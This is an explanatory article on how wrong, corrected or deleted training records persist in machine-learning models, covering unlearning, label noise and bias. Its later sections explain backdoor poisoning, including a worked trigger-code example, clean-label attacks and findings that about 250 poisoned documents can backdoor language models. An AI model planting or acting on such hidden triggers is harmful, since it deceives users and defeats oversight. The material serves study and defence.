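# Data poisoning through corrected or deleted records

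## What stays in a model after a record is corrected or deleted

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan, for example, developers collect records of past loans, and a training procedure fits a model to them. Banks, hospitals and public authorities use such models, and much of the training data comes from ordinary databases that people regularly correct and prune. When a clerk fixes a payment entered under the wrong name, or a company deletes a customer's file at her request, the database changes at once, but the answers of a model trained on an earlier copy continue to depend on the old entry.

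Some of these old entries are honest mistakes. Others come from data poisoning, in which attackers add or alter training data to make the resulting model behave as they wish. In either case, correcting the database does not by itself correct the model. How hard the model is to correct depends on how it incorporated the data.

### Records, labels and weights

A record is one item of training data, such as a table row, an image or a document. Many records have a label, the answer the model should learn to give for that item. For example, a lender's record might hold a borrower's income, district and loan size, with the label "defaulted" or "repaid". These labels name classes, the categories the model sorts its inputs into. Developers usually train on a snapshot, a copy of the data frozen at one moment, while the live database keeps changing.

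The model itself is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, called weights. A neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units, can have billions of them. Training is a search for the weights that give the smallest average error over the snapshot. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this empirical risk minimisation. For a snapshot of n records with inputs x and labels y, the goal is

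$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{loss}\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here f is the model's output for record i when the model's weights are w, and the loss is a number that grows as the output moves further from the label. The formula uses the recorded label even if it is wrong, so the procedure favours weights that reproduce wrong labels too.

For large models no one can solve this in a single step. The computer starts from random weights, picks a record (in practice a small batch), and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

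$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla_w \, \mathrm{loss}\big(f_{w_t}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The gradient ∇ gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and the learning rate η is a small constant that sets the step size. After many steps, the developers keep the weights and can set the snapshot aside.

Some records have no effect on the final model. The perceptron, a simple classifier from the 1950s, changes its weights only when it gets a record wrong or nearly wrong, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* points out that removing a record that never triggered such a change leaves the final model exactly as it was. This is less likely to hold for a mislabelled record, which contradicts its neighbours and is therefore the sort of record that a model gets wrong early in training and then adjusts to.

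### Where a record survives

The places to look for a record are the source database, the snapshot, and the model's weights. An ordinary correction reaches only the database. The snapshot is a separate copy, and a team may hold several from different dates. The weights contain no row or file that anyone could open and edit.

Models derived from the first one are a fourth place where a record's influence can remain. Developers often train a model further on a narrower task (fine-tuning), or train a second "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" (distillation). Neither process needs the original record. Experiments on an effect called subliminal learning suggest that a trait can pass from one model to the next through data that shows no visible sign of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises a set-up by Cloud and colleagues, who instructed a teacher to be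 obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a student on that output, which did not mention cats, and the student sometimes showed the same obsession.

Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that it does not appear when teacher and student come from different starting models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites newer work in which it does cross between models if the queries vary enough in meaning. The title of the paper on LoRA, a low-compute method of fine-tuning, attributes the whole effect to that method. Also, the cat trait came from an instruction, so the experiment doesn't prove that a single wrong record travels this way. It does mean that someone could search a student's training data for traces of a teacher's fault and find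 none.

The fifth place is the model's own output, when it is reused as training data. A lender may write a computed credit score into an applicant's file, and the next snapshot then includes the score alongside her income and address. Correcting the data used to compute the score does not recompute it. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, guidance from the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, gives credit scores as an example of an earlier analysis that developers feed into a later model.

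### Models that keep their records and models that do not

Some models do store their records. A k-nearest-neighbours model makes a prediction for a new case by finding the k most similar records and taking a vote or an average among them. If someone corrects one of those records, the next prediction reflects the correction without retraining. Shrishak considers recommendation systems of this type well suited to exact removal because they work with sparse data, meaning that each user has interacted with only a few of the available items. This assessment appears in *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, a report that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) commissioned and received in March 2024.

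The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Orientierungshilfe zu empfohlenen technischen und organisatorischen Maßnahmen* (2025), guidance from Germany's data protection authorities, makes the same distinction when discussing deployment. A neural network runs without its training data, and the authorities advise developers not to ship the data with it, but a nearest-neighbours model needs its records to run. Those records must therefore be shipped with the model, sometimes to every user's device, and a correction must then reach every copy.

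Some systems are mixed cases. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, keep a small number of key training examples inside the model and discard the rest. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model looks up passages in a separate knowledge base before it answers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2025), notes that operators can change the information such a system uses without retraining it. That is true of information in the knowledge base, but if the same document was also in the language model's training data, its effect on the weights remains.

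Shrishak calls machine-learning models "compressed versions of the training data", which is only loosely true of the largest ones. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) separated what a model retains about its particular dataset from what it has learned about the process that produced the data. To measure only the first, they trained models on random strings of bits, which contain no general pattern to learn. The models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could store about 3.6 gigabytes, whereas developers trained one model of that size on about 7 terabytes of text. This estimate extrapolates from models with at most 1.5 billion weights, but the gap is so wide that most records cannot be stored word for word.

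The ICO, in *Debunking data protection myths about AI*, rejects some developers' argument that models do not "store" personal data, and its guidance warns that outsiders can sometimes recover training records from the way a model behaves. But a record can change a model's answers even if it cannot be recovered, as a very small model can show, so recovery is the wrong test for the purposes of correction.

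### The lender's model

Suppose a lender estimates the risk of default in each district from past loans. The snapshot holds 50 records for one district. Five are for borrowers who defaulted. Another five are for borrowers who repaid but were mistakenly recorded as defaulting. The other 40 are correctly marked as repaid.

The model has a single weight, p, for the district, and each record's label, y, is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. Training minimizes the average squared error, (p − y)², so p becomes the mean of the labels. The snapshot contains ten 1s among 50 records, so the model learns a default rate of 20%, while the true rate is 10%. The lender refuses applicants wherever the estimated risk exceeds 15%, so it refuses everyone in the district, including people whose own records were always correct and people who had no record.

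The lender then discovers the five false defaults and corrects them in the database. The number in the model is still 20%, and the refusals continue. What happens next depends on whether the lender retrains the model and which data it uses.

| What the lender does | Defaults / records in training | Learned risk | Decision at a 15% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the database only | 10 / 50 | 20% | Refuse |
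| Retrains with the five records corrected | 5 / 50 | 10% | Lend |
| Retrains with the five records deleted | 5 / 45 | 11.1% | Lend |

Deletion removes the false defaults, but it also removes the evidence that five people in the district repaid their loans, so the estimate ends up slightly too high. At a cut-off of 15%, this doesn't change the lender's decision. At 11%, the lender would accept the district after a correction but refuse it after a deletion.

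If only one of the five borrowers in the example complains, and the lender corrects her record and even retrains the model, the estimate falls to 9 in 50, or 18%, and she still cannot borrow. The estimate falls below the cut-off only after three corrections, when it reaches 14%.

How much an erroneous record matters depends on how many other records inform the same answer. If the lender has 100,000 records nationwide, five false defaults raise the national default rate by 0.005 percentage points and the district's by ten. The ICO observes that a single inaccuracy in training data may matter less than one in a record on which an organisation acts directly, because a wrong address among many "would barely affect the overall statistical accuracy of the model". It adds that organisations may not ignore requests on that ground. The observation is fair for overall accuracy, but an overall score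 will not reveal a large error in one district.

### Why a neural network is harder to repair

If the lender has kept the two totals, ten defaults and 50 records, it can easily subtract the five false defaults and get the right answer. A neural network has no such totals. Shrishak sets out four obstacles to making this kind of correction in a neural network, in a report that gives the author's views and not the EDPB's official position. The list comes from *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019).

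No one knows how a given record affects the weights of a deep network. The best-known methods estimate it with influence functions. Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) approximates how a model's predictions would change without one training record, without retraining the model. The derivation assumes a loss with a single lowest point, which deep networks do not have, although the paper also explores relaxing that assumption. The calculation needs second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a large network.

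Training also involves chance. The computer draws batches of records at random, shuffles their order on each pass, and often runs parallel processes that finish at unpredictable moments, so two runs of the same program on the same data can produce different models. In a toy version of the lender's model, the weight starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the label of each record in turn. A false default (label 1) followed by a repaid loan (label 0) takes the weight to 0.5 and then back to 0.25. If the repaid loan comes first, the weight ends at 0.5.

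The third obstacle is that training is incremental. Each update starts from weights that all earlier updates have shaped. In the same toy example, suppose the lender had logged every step and tried to remove the false default by subtracting its step of 0.5 from the final weight of 0.25. The result would be −0.25, an impossible default rate. A weight trained on the repaid loan alone would be 0. The subtraction fails because the second step depended on the first. In federated learning, many parties train on their own data and send only updates to a central server. Shrishak notes that the problem extends to this setting, because a party that contributes once still influences every later update to the shared model.

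Finally, many different settings of a network's weights fit the snapshot about equally well. Which one the learning algorithm reaches depends partly on the choice of optimiser and on chance, so the outcome is hard to trace to a record. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that training on the same data can produce different weights, and that different data can produce the same weights. Comparing weights before and after a repair therefore cannot show whether a record's effect is gone.

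Some of these obstacles are easier to overcome than others. Developers can fix the order of the data and save copies of the weights during training, and Shrishak regards some of the randomness as a design choice that developers could change. If they saved a copy before the record entered training, they can resume from it without the record. If they did not, Bourtoule and colleagues regard retraining from scratch as the most convincing option. Other methods need less computation, but according to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), the accuracy of most of them is still poorly understood.

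### Error, attack and remedy

The lender's calculation would give the same result if a competitor had planted the five false defaults. Intent separates an error from data poisoning, which NIST defines as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. In NIST's example, a square of white pixels in an image makes the model assign a label the attacker chose. Such a model can work normally on ordinary inputs, whereas the lender's model is wrong about its district every time, and anyone who compared its estimate with actual repayments would notice. Poisoned records can create a backdoor, but so can direct tampering with the weights, which is why the Datenschutzkonferenz tells developers to check the trustworthiness of pre-trained models before building on them.

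Correction alters a record, and deletion removes it from a dataset. An organisation can do either in the database, the snapshot or both without changing the model's weights. Machine unlearning changes the weights and aims to make the model behave as if certain records had never been in its training data. Unlearning the five false defaults would at best give the lender the 11.1% that follows from deletion. To reach 10%, the model also has to learn that those five borrowers repaid. Shrishak therefore treats rectification, the legal term for correcting personal data, as erasure followed by the inclusion of new data.

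## How wrong records create spurious classes and bias

The five false defaults in the lender's data shut a whole district out of credit without needing a trigger. Collecting more records can reduce the effect of some errors, because some push an estimate up, others push it down, and the model ends up close to the truth. This requires the errors to be random, independent of one another, and few compared with the correct records that bear on the same answer.

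### When errors average out

Suppose the lender's staff make typing slips when they enter applicants' incomes. Each slip is as likely to raise the figure as to lower it, and the typical size of a slip (its standard deviation, σ) is £1,000. The average of n incomes then has a typical error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which is £100 for 100 records and £10 for 10,000. This is random error, and more data shrinks it.

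Systematic error shifts values in the same direction. If one branch's form asks for income before tax and every other branch records income after tax, that branch's figures might all be £500 too high. Their average is then also £500 too high, whether the branch has 100 customers or a million, and extra records only make the lender more confident in the wrong figure.

Errors that are random in direction can also fail to cancel if many records share the same error. Suppose a faulty spreadsheet shifts all the incomes in each batch of 100 by one random amount, typically £1,000. A file of 10,000 records then contains only 100 independent errors, so the average is typically off by £100, rather than the £10 expected if each record had its own error. Copying has the same effect on web text, where one mistaken article on 300 sites looks like 300 sources.

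Whether errors are few depends on the answer in question. Imagine a model that gives the most common answer it has seen on each topic, with two possible answers per topic and 10% of records wrong. If a topic has three records, the wrong answer wins when two or three of them are wrong, which happens with probability

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

The model gets about 280 of 10,000 such topics wrong. For a topic with 101 records, the chance of a wrong answer is practically zero. But if more than half the records on a topic tend to be wrong, collecting more records makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer.

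Labels are less forgiving than incomes. A loan marked "repaid" can only be wrong in one direction. If a share e of all labels flips at random and the true default rate is p, the model learns the rate

$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = p + e(1-2p)$$

If 10% of a district's loans truly default and 10% of labels are flipped at random, the model learns a default rate of 18%, which is above the lender's 15% cut-off. The rate rises because repaid loans outnumber defaults nine to one, so more repaid loans are mislabeled as defaults than the reverse. Adding more data with the same error rate does not bring it back down. The model can still identify the more likely outcome, because the learned rate stays below one half whenever the true default rate and the error rate are both below one half.

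Large, varied datasets therefore absorb label noise only when the flips are equally likely for every class and group, fewer than half the labels are flipped, there are plenty of records for each answer, and the user wants only the likeliest class. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs can come close to meeting these conditions, but a lender with a 15% cut-off cannot, because it needs to know whether a probability is above or below 15%.

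### A small share of false text

In a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber, Oermann and colleagues tested how little false text it takes to change a language model's medical answers. According to NYU Langone, the health system where Oermann is a neurosurgeon, the team simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, using AI-written medical misinformation. Corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. The most popular open-source tests for medical language models failed to detect the poisoned models.

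One part in 100,000 of a 7-terabyte training set is 70 megabytes, or roughly 70 million characters of plain text. The influence of false text also depends on its share of the text on the same subject, rather than its share of the whole dataset. If articles about a certain vaccine made up 0.01% of a dataset, adding false ones equal to 0.001% would make one passage in eleven on that vaccine false. Stranger claims may have hardly any text contradicting them. One of the team's examples was a fabricated study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthesia, which few authors have had reason to rebut.

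The result is evidence against assuming that a share of bad data as small as 0.001% must be harmless. It does not mean that any errors at that rate are dangerous, because these falsehoods were deliberately written to push in one direction, while scattered honest mistakes about a vaccine would partly contradict one another.

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) covers 24 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and finds that larger ones learn harmful behaviour faster, even from very little harmful data, so making a model larger does not protect it. Its cases include careless data curation as well as deliberate attacks. A plausible explanation is that larger models generally learn more from each example, including bad ones.

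### What counts as a spurious class

A spurious class is a category, entity or fact that a model has learned only because records were wrong. It would disappear if the same model were trained on the same snapshot with those records corrected, whereas a real category that the model had learned badly would survive with somewhat different boundaries. Language models also invent things that no record contains, such as references to articles that don't exist, but this is a different fault because correcting records would not remove them.

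Suppose a credit bureau merges the files of two women who share a name and a date of birth. The combined file has two employers, two addresses and one default. A recommendation system that learns a profile for each customer would then learn one for a spurious entity, a woman who does not exist. Separating the files would remove her. Deleting the merged file would too, but it would also erase both real women's histories. The lender's district model doesn't represent individuals, so the same merger would only make its count wrong by one. Whether a wrong record creates a spurious class therefore depends on the model as well as the record.

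A misused diagnosis code is harder to classify, because there is no sharp line between a spurious class and a label error. For example, a hospital's software might have no code for a routine heart scan, so staff book the scan under the code for a rare heart disease. After ten years, 1,000 patients have the code, but 950 of them never had the disease. A model trained to predict the disease will mostly pick out healthy people who are due for a scan. One could argue that the model only learned a real class badly, since the disease would still be a class of 50 patients after correction. The large group the model learned to pick out could also be called spurious, since it exists only because of the wrong codes. If only 50 of the 1,000 codes had been wrong, correction would leave nearly the same group, and "label error" would be the better description.

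The hospital would have trouble noticing the problem. Any records it held back from training to test the model would contain the same misuse, so the model would score well. Methods that find label errors by flagging records labeled differently from similar ones would also work poorly, because the wrong records are consistent with each other and outnumber the right ones.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two 1950s articles in *Bacteriological Reviews*, where digitisation joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase reappeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently through mistranslation, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. A Russian chemist noticed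 it in 2022, according to Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers withdrawn research. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it.

Snoswell and colleagues tested which language models had learned the nonsense term by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently supplied the term, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The team compared what is known about the models' training data and concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. A prompt taken from the faulty papers makes the faulty ending more likely, so the test is better evidence that the models had learned the phrase than that they would recommend the technique to a student.

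The belief that vegetative electron microscopy is a technique is spurious, because it comes entirely from a scanning error and a translation error. But the phrase itself is now a legitimate subject, with news articles explaining how it arose, and a model trained on perfectly corrected data should still recognise it as a mistake. Snoswell and colleagues therefore warn against filtering out every document that contains the phrase, because that would also delete the explanations.

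### When the correction is in the training data too

Journals publicly retract seriously flawed articles, so the web text used to train a language model may include both a claim and its retraction. If corrections affected models as they affect careful readers, a famous retraction would be the easiest correction for a model to learn.

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, chose 217 articles that had been retracted or otherwise called into question and had attracted heavy attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media. In September 2024 they gave ChatGPT 4o-mini the title and abstract of each article and asked it to rate the research quality, 30 times per article. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem. ChatGPT gave 73% of the articles an average grade between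 "internationally excellent" and "world leading". The model's training cutoff explains little of this, because only eight of the articles first attracted serious concern after it.

The team had also accidentally submitted two items with the retraction notice in place of the abstract, and the model graded them 1.01 and 1.13 on a four-point scale. It could evidently respond to a notice in its input, but it did not connect the other articles with notices that might have been in its training data.

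Asking for a quality rating is an indirect test, so the team also extracted 61 claims from retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. They left out articles that journals had withdrawn only for duplication or ethical violations, since such articles may well be right. About two-thirds of the answers were positive: 44% called the claim true or probably true, 13% called it partly true, and roughly 10% called it consistent with research. Only 1% called it false. Twelve claims got a "true" every time. A retracted claim can still be correct, so a positive answer is not always an error, but one claim wrongly named a fossil species as the earliest known cheetah. The only specimen was a forgery, and the journal had retracted the article in 2012. The model's answers were more cautious on some health topics, and three of the five claims that always received doubtful answers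 concerned COVID-19.

A model may know of a retraction but not mention it unless asked, so Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models directly whether articles had been retracted. All 161 articles had been retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models ran offline, so they could not look anything up. GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of the articles as retracted, Gemma 3 27B identified 16%, and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 12%. The models often gave wrong reasons for the retractions they identified.

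All three models correctly identified the same 14 articles as retracted, where independent guessing at those rates would have produced an overlap of about 0.5, so some knowledge of retractions had reached the weights. For most articles, the models seemed not to use any such knowledge, and they often replied that the supplied text gave no indication of a retraction, as if the question had been about the abstract alone. Thelwall suggests that the models may store the information in a form they can rarely retrieve from a title and abstract. The amount of uncorrected text probably matters too, because a celebrated finding can appear in hundreds of news stories, citations and summaries that a retraction notice leaves unchanged.

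False alarms were rare in a comparison set of articles from eight journals, where the models wrongly declared a retraction in 55 of about 49,000 usable answers, or 0.11%. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test with a different design and a much higher rate of false alarms. Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references, including 50 retracted and 50 valid papers by the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt, who has more retractions than anyone else. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers, compared with 4.5% of valid papers by other researchers named J. Boldt. Thelwall's prompts had not included authors' names. These results suggest that a model can learn that an author has retractions and apply this to everything the author wrote,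 which biases it against the valid papers.

Tools that search the literature can also miss retractions. Between June and September 2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted articles. The questions ranged from a general overview of the topic to whether and why the article had been retracted. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight articles. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are made for researchers, did so for none. The scoring was strict, and a tool that called an article "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction got no credit. Still, in eight of 15 cases SciSpace included the retracted article without a warning in its topic overview, where an unsuspecting reader would accept it.

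### How wrong records produce bias

Bias is error that falls systematically on one group or in one direction. Wrong records can produce it even if every mistake is random. Suppose two groups of borrowers both default at a rate of 10%. For one group, the lender mislabels 2% of loans at random. The other group's records come from an older system that mislabels 10% at random. By the formula for flipped labels, the learned default rates are 11.6% and 18%. At a cut-off of 15%, the lender accepts the first group and refuses the second, although the groups are equally reliable.

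Mistakes that consistently confuse two particular classes can also do this. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) uses the interclass confusion test, which creates such confusion deliberately, to try out repair methods.

Data can be biased even when few of the records are identifiably false. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) examines predictive policing, in which software forecasts crime from police records and helps to decide where officers go. Many departments had built such systems on data from periods of documented racial bias and unlawful conduct. The paper's case studies are Chicago, New Orleans and Maricopa County in Arizona. It uses the term "dirty data" for the resulting records, whether inaccurate or skewed. A fabricated report is an inaccurate record. But if officers stop people far more often in one neighbourhood, each stop may be recorded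 accurately while the collection as a whole gives a false picture of where offences happen. Checking records one at a time would not reveal this, and there may be no individual entry to correct.

The legal and historical evidence, drawn from court-monitored settlements and US Department of Justice investigations, shows that unlawful practices and predictive systems overlapped in the same places. Richardson and colleagues conclude that systems that use such data "cannot escape the legacies" of the practices behind them. Measuring how far off a given forecast was requires an independent measure of crime, which police records cannot provide.

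### How decisions create records that confirm the error

Once a model is in use, its decisions help determine what the next snapshot contains. The Berkman Klein Center's *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, an announcement of a talk by Richardson, refers to "self-reinforcing feedback loops" in criminal justice.

Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but because of past bias, 60% of recorded offences come from the first and 40% from the second. If a department divides its patrols in those proportions, and officers record offences in proportion to the time they spend in each place, the new records are again split 60 to 40. The forecast therefore appears exactly right every year. If the department instead concentrates patrols more heavily in the first neighbourhood, for example by allocating them in proportion to the square of past records, that neighbourhood's share of recorded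 offences rises to 69% after one round and about 84% after two.

This loop makes late correction much less effective. Even if the department eventually discards all the records from the biased period, its later records contain the same split, and new ones will too until the patrol pattern changes. The officers who made these later records may have behaved properly, and nothing in the records shows that they result from the old error.

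The lender, by contrast, gets no new repayment data from the district because it refuses everyone there, so the file stays at ten defaults in 50 records. Meanwhile, new repayments come in from elsewhere and the model's overall accuracy improves, which makes the error in this district even harder to spot. The lender could get new data by approving some applicants there regardless of the estimate. If it made 100 such loans and 10% defaulted, the district would have 20 defaults in 150 records, or 13.3%, which is back under the cut-off even with the five false defaults still in the file. The lender would pay for this information through its losses on the ten bad loans.

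An error can also lead to events that make it true. Suppose the lender charges the district higher interest to cover the supposed risk, instead of refusing to lend there. Some borrowers who would have managed the normal payments now fall behind. Their defaults are genuine, and a later audit that checked each record against the bank statements would find nothing to correct.

The same loop can occur in text. If researchers use a language model to draft or polish a paper and it inserts "vegetative electron microscopy", the published paper becomes another source of training data for the next model. Snoswell and colleagues found that the phrase appeared more often in the 2020s and suspected that language models contributed. Their completion tests show that the models can produce the phrase, but not how many of the 22 papers got it from a language model.

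### Bias from deleting correct records

Deletion also changes a dataset, and whether the change is harmless depends on who requests it. Researchers usually test machine unlearning by removing records chosen at random. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, argue that real requests will depend on people's wishes, characteristics and social circles, and on the data itself. Requests may also come in blocks, as in their example of a guild of romance authors that votes on whether all its members should withdraw their books from a model's training data. Such deletions are not random or independent, and there may be many of them.

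*Group-robust Machine Unlearning* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which 44.4% of removal requests concerning news websites were about crimes or professional wrongdoing, and another that found wealthier and more educated people were more likely to request removal.

Suppose the lender has corrected its five false defaults, so that the district has five defaults in 50 records and an estimated risk of 10%. Then 20 of the 45 borrowers who repaid ask for erasure, perhaps because they are better off and more aware of their rights. When the lender deletes their records and retrains, the estimate rises to five in 30, or 16.7%, and the lender refuses the district credit again, even though every remaining record is correct. If three of the five defaulters had asked for erasure instead, the estimate would have dropped to two in 47, or 4.3%, and the lender would have underestimated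 the district's risk.

De Min and colleagues measured the effect in image classifiers. In their main experiments, they deleted half of one group's records and no others, then retrained the models from scratch. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the group was men whom annotators had labelled attractive. In FairFace, where the task was to estimate age, the group was Black people aged 20 to 29. In Waterbirds, it was pictures of water birds against a land background.

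| Dataset | Group's accuracy before deletion | After deletion and retraining | After retraining with reweighting | Overall accuracy, before and after plain retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 67.3% | 56.9% | 67.8% | 82.8%, 82.3% |
| FairFace | 71.2% | 58.7% | 69.6% | 57.2%, 56.5% |
| Waterbirds | 56.6% | 49.4% | 51.6% | 87.7%, 86.5% |

On CelebA, the group's accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points, while overall accuracy fell by half a point. Three existing methods of approximate unlearning, which adjust the weights instead of retraining, left the group with even lower accuracy, between 42.6% and 48.8%. The set-up is a deliberate worst case, and the differences between methods on CelebA were small when only a tenth of the group's records were deleted.

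Deleting records at the same rate may harm smaller or disadvantaged groups more than others. *Enabling Group Fairness in Graph Unlearning via Bi-level Debiasing* (2025) compared deletions on a German credit dataset, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Removing a given share of the unprivileged group's records introduced more bias than removing the same share of the privileged group's.

The deletion technique can add to the problem. SISA, a method from Bourtoule and colleagues, splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. According to the subtitle of *No Matter How You Slice It* (Koch and Soll, 2023), this method "comes at the expense of minority classes", and *Fair Machine Unlearning* (2023) cites that paper as showing that sharding poses a risk to fairness. One possible cause is that each model gets very few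 records of a small class. If a class has 40 records and the developer uses 20 shards, each model trains on about two of them, and a single deletion may remove half of one model's examples of that class. Standard benchmarks may miss such damage because, as *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes, they measure how well a model forgets and how useful it remains, but not whether errors shift onto related groups.

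Reweighting, the simple remedy in the table, draws the remaining records of a depleted group more often during retraining, so that the group has the same weight as before. In the lender's district, each of the 25 remaining repaid loans would count as 45/25, or 1.8, loans, and the estimate would return to five in 50. The lender can do this only if it has kept a tally of how many borrowers of each kind have left. Reweighting also assumes that those who stayed resemble those who left, and it cannot restore lost variety. On Waterbirds, a small dataset, it recovered only 2.2 of the 7.2 lost points, which De Min and colleagues attribute to the network overfitting the few remaining images.

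## How poisoned records plant a backdoor

A backdoor is harder to notice than the lender's bias because the model behaves normally unless an input contains the trigger, in which case it does what the attacker chose.

Researchers measure these two conditions separately. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model handles correctly. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. A test set of ordinary inputs measures only clean accuracy. If the trigger occurs in one input out of 100,000, a test set of 10,000 inputs has about a 10% chance of containing it, and even then the error would look like any other mistake.

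Attackers can also make an unpoisoned model fail by altering its input at the time of use, for example by changing a photograph's pixels until a classifier mislabels it. This exploits a weakness that nobody planted, so there is no bad record to correct. To tell this attack from a backdoor, a developer can give the same input to a second model trained without the suspect records. If that model also fails, the records are not the cause.

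Malware scanners look for malicious code hidden in a model's files, but a backdoor learned from data consists of ordinary weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends such scanners against tampered code and treats poisoned models as a subtler problem.

### Why training learns the hidden rule

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers in *BadNets* (2017). They trained one model on photographs of road signs, including some that showed a sign with a small sticker and were falsely labelled. The model classified signs without the sticker correctly but identified a stop sign with the sticker as a speed-limit sign.

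Nobody programs such a rule. The model learns it because, in the training data, the trigger predicts the false label every time and no honest record contradicts it. The lender's model can illustrate this with one more adjustable number. Suppose 30% of loans in a second district default, so the lender refuses everyone there. The snapshot also contains four planted records from this district, all marked as repaid and all with the same odd code in the comments field. The model estimates

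$$\text{risk} = p + v\,t$$

where p belongs to the district, v belongs to the code, and t is 1 if an application contains the code and 0 if it does not. With squared error and learning rate η, record i changes v by

$$-2\eta\,(p + v\,t_i - y_i)\,t_i$$

For every honest record t is 0, which makes the change to v 0, so only the planted records move v. Training ends with p at 30% and v at minus 30 percentage points, so the model assigns zero risk to any applicant in the district who enters the code. Another million honest loans with the same default rate would not change v, provided none contained the code.

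This is why attackers often prefer rare triggers. If 40 honest applicants had used the same code and 12 of them had defaulted, the estimated risk for the code would be 12 in 44, or 27.3%, and the lender would still refuse.

Four records would rarely be enough to backdoor a neural network, because the network has no weight set aside for the trigger and must first learn to detect it, and because many training methods penalise large weights.

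### Poisoned records with correct labels

A clerk could expose the four planted loans as false by comparing them with bank statements. But in clean-label poisoning, every altered record keeps a label that looks right to a human checker. For example, an attacker could add a small white patch to genuine 7s in the training data for a handwritten-digit classifier and leave their labels alone. The patch would then occur only with 7s, and the classifier may come to treat it as a sign of a 7.

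*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) points out that the attack is difficult because the model can recognise a 7 from its shape and ignore the patch. In a typical classifier, each record changes the weights in proportion to the remaining error. If the classifier already gives a genuine 7 a probability of 99%, the error is 0.01, and the record teaches it almost nothing about the patch. If the digit were hard to read and the probability were 50%, the error would be 0.5 and the effect on the weights fifty times as strong. Clean-label attacks therefore make the natural features of the altered images less informative, an approach that Clarke and colleagues trace to work from 2019.

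Reviewing labels does not help against this kind of poison, because the labels are correct. A reviewer would have to notice the patch or discover that the images share a source. Text may have no labels to review, because a language model learns by predicting each word in a document from the words before it. A poisoned document can also be grammatical and plausible throughout.

### How many documents an attacker needs

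Earlier research on poisoning language models generally assumed that the attacker controls a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so under this assumption larger models would be harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and were trained on about 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the clean text to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise.

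They measured success by perplexity, which is higher for less probable text. An increase of 50 after the trigger means noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size tested, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's tokens would have required about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

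In the main comparison, larger models were also trained on more text, so the effect of one difference might have masked the effect of the other. The team also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The number of poisoned documents still determined the outcome.

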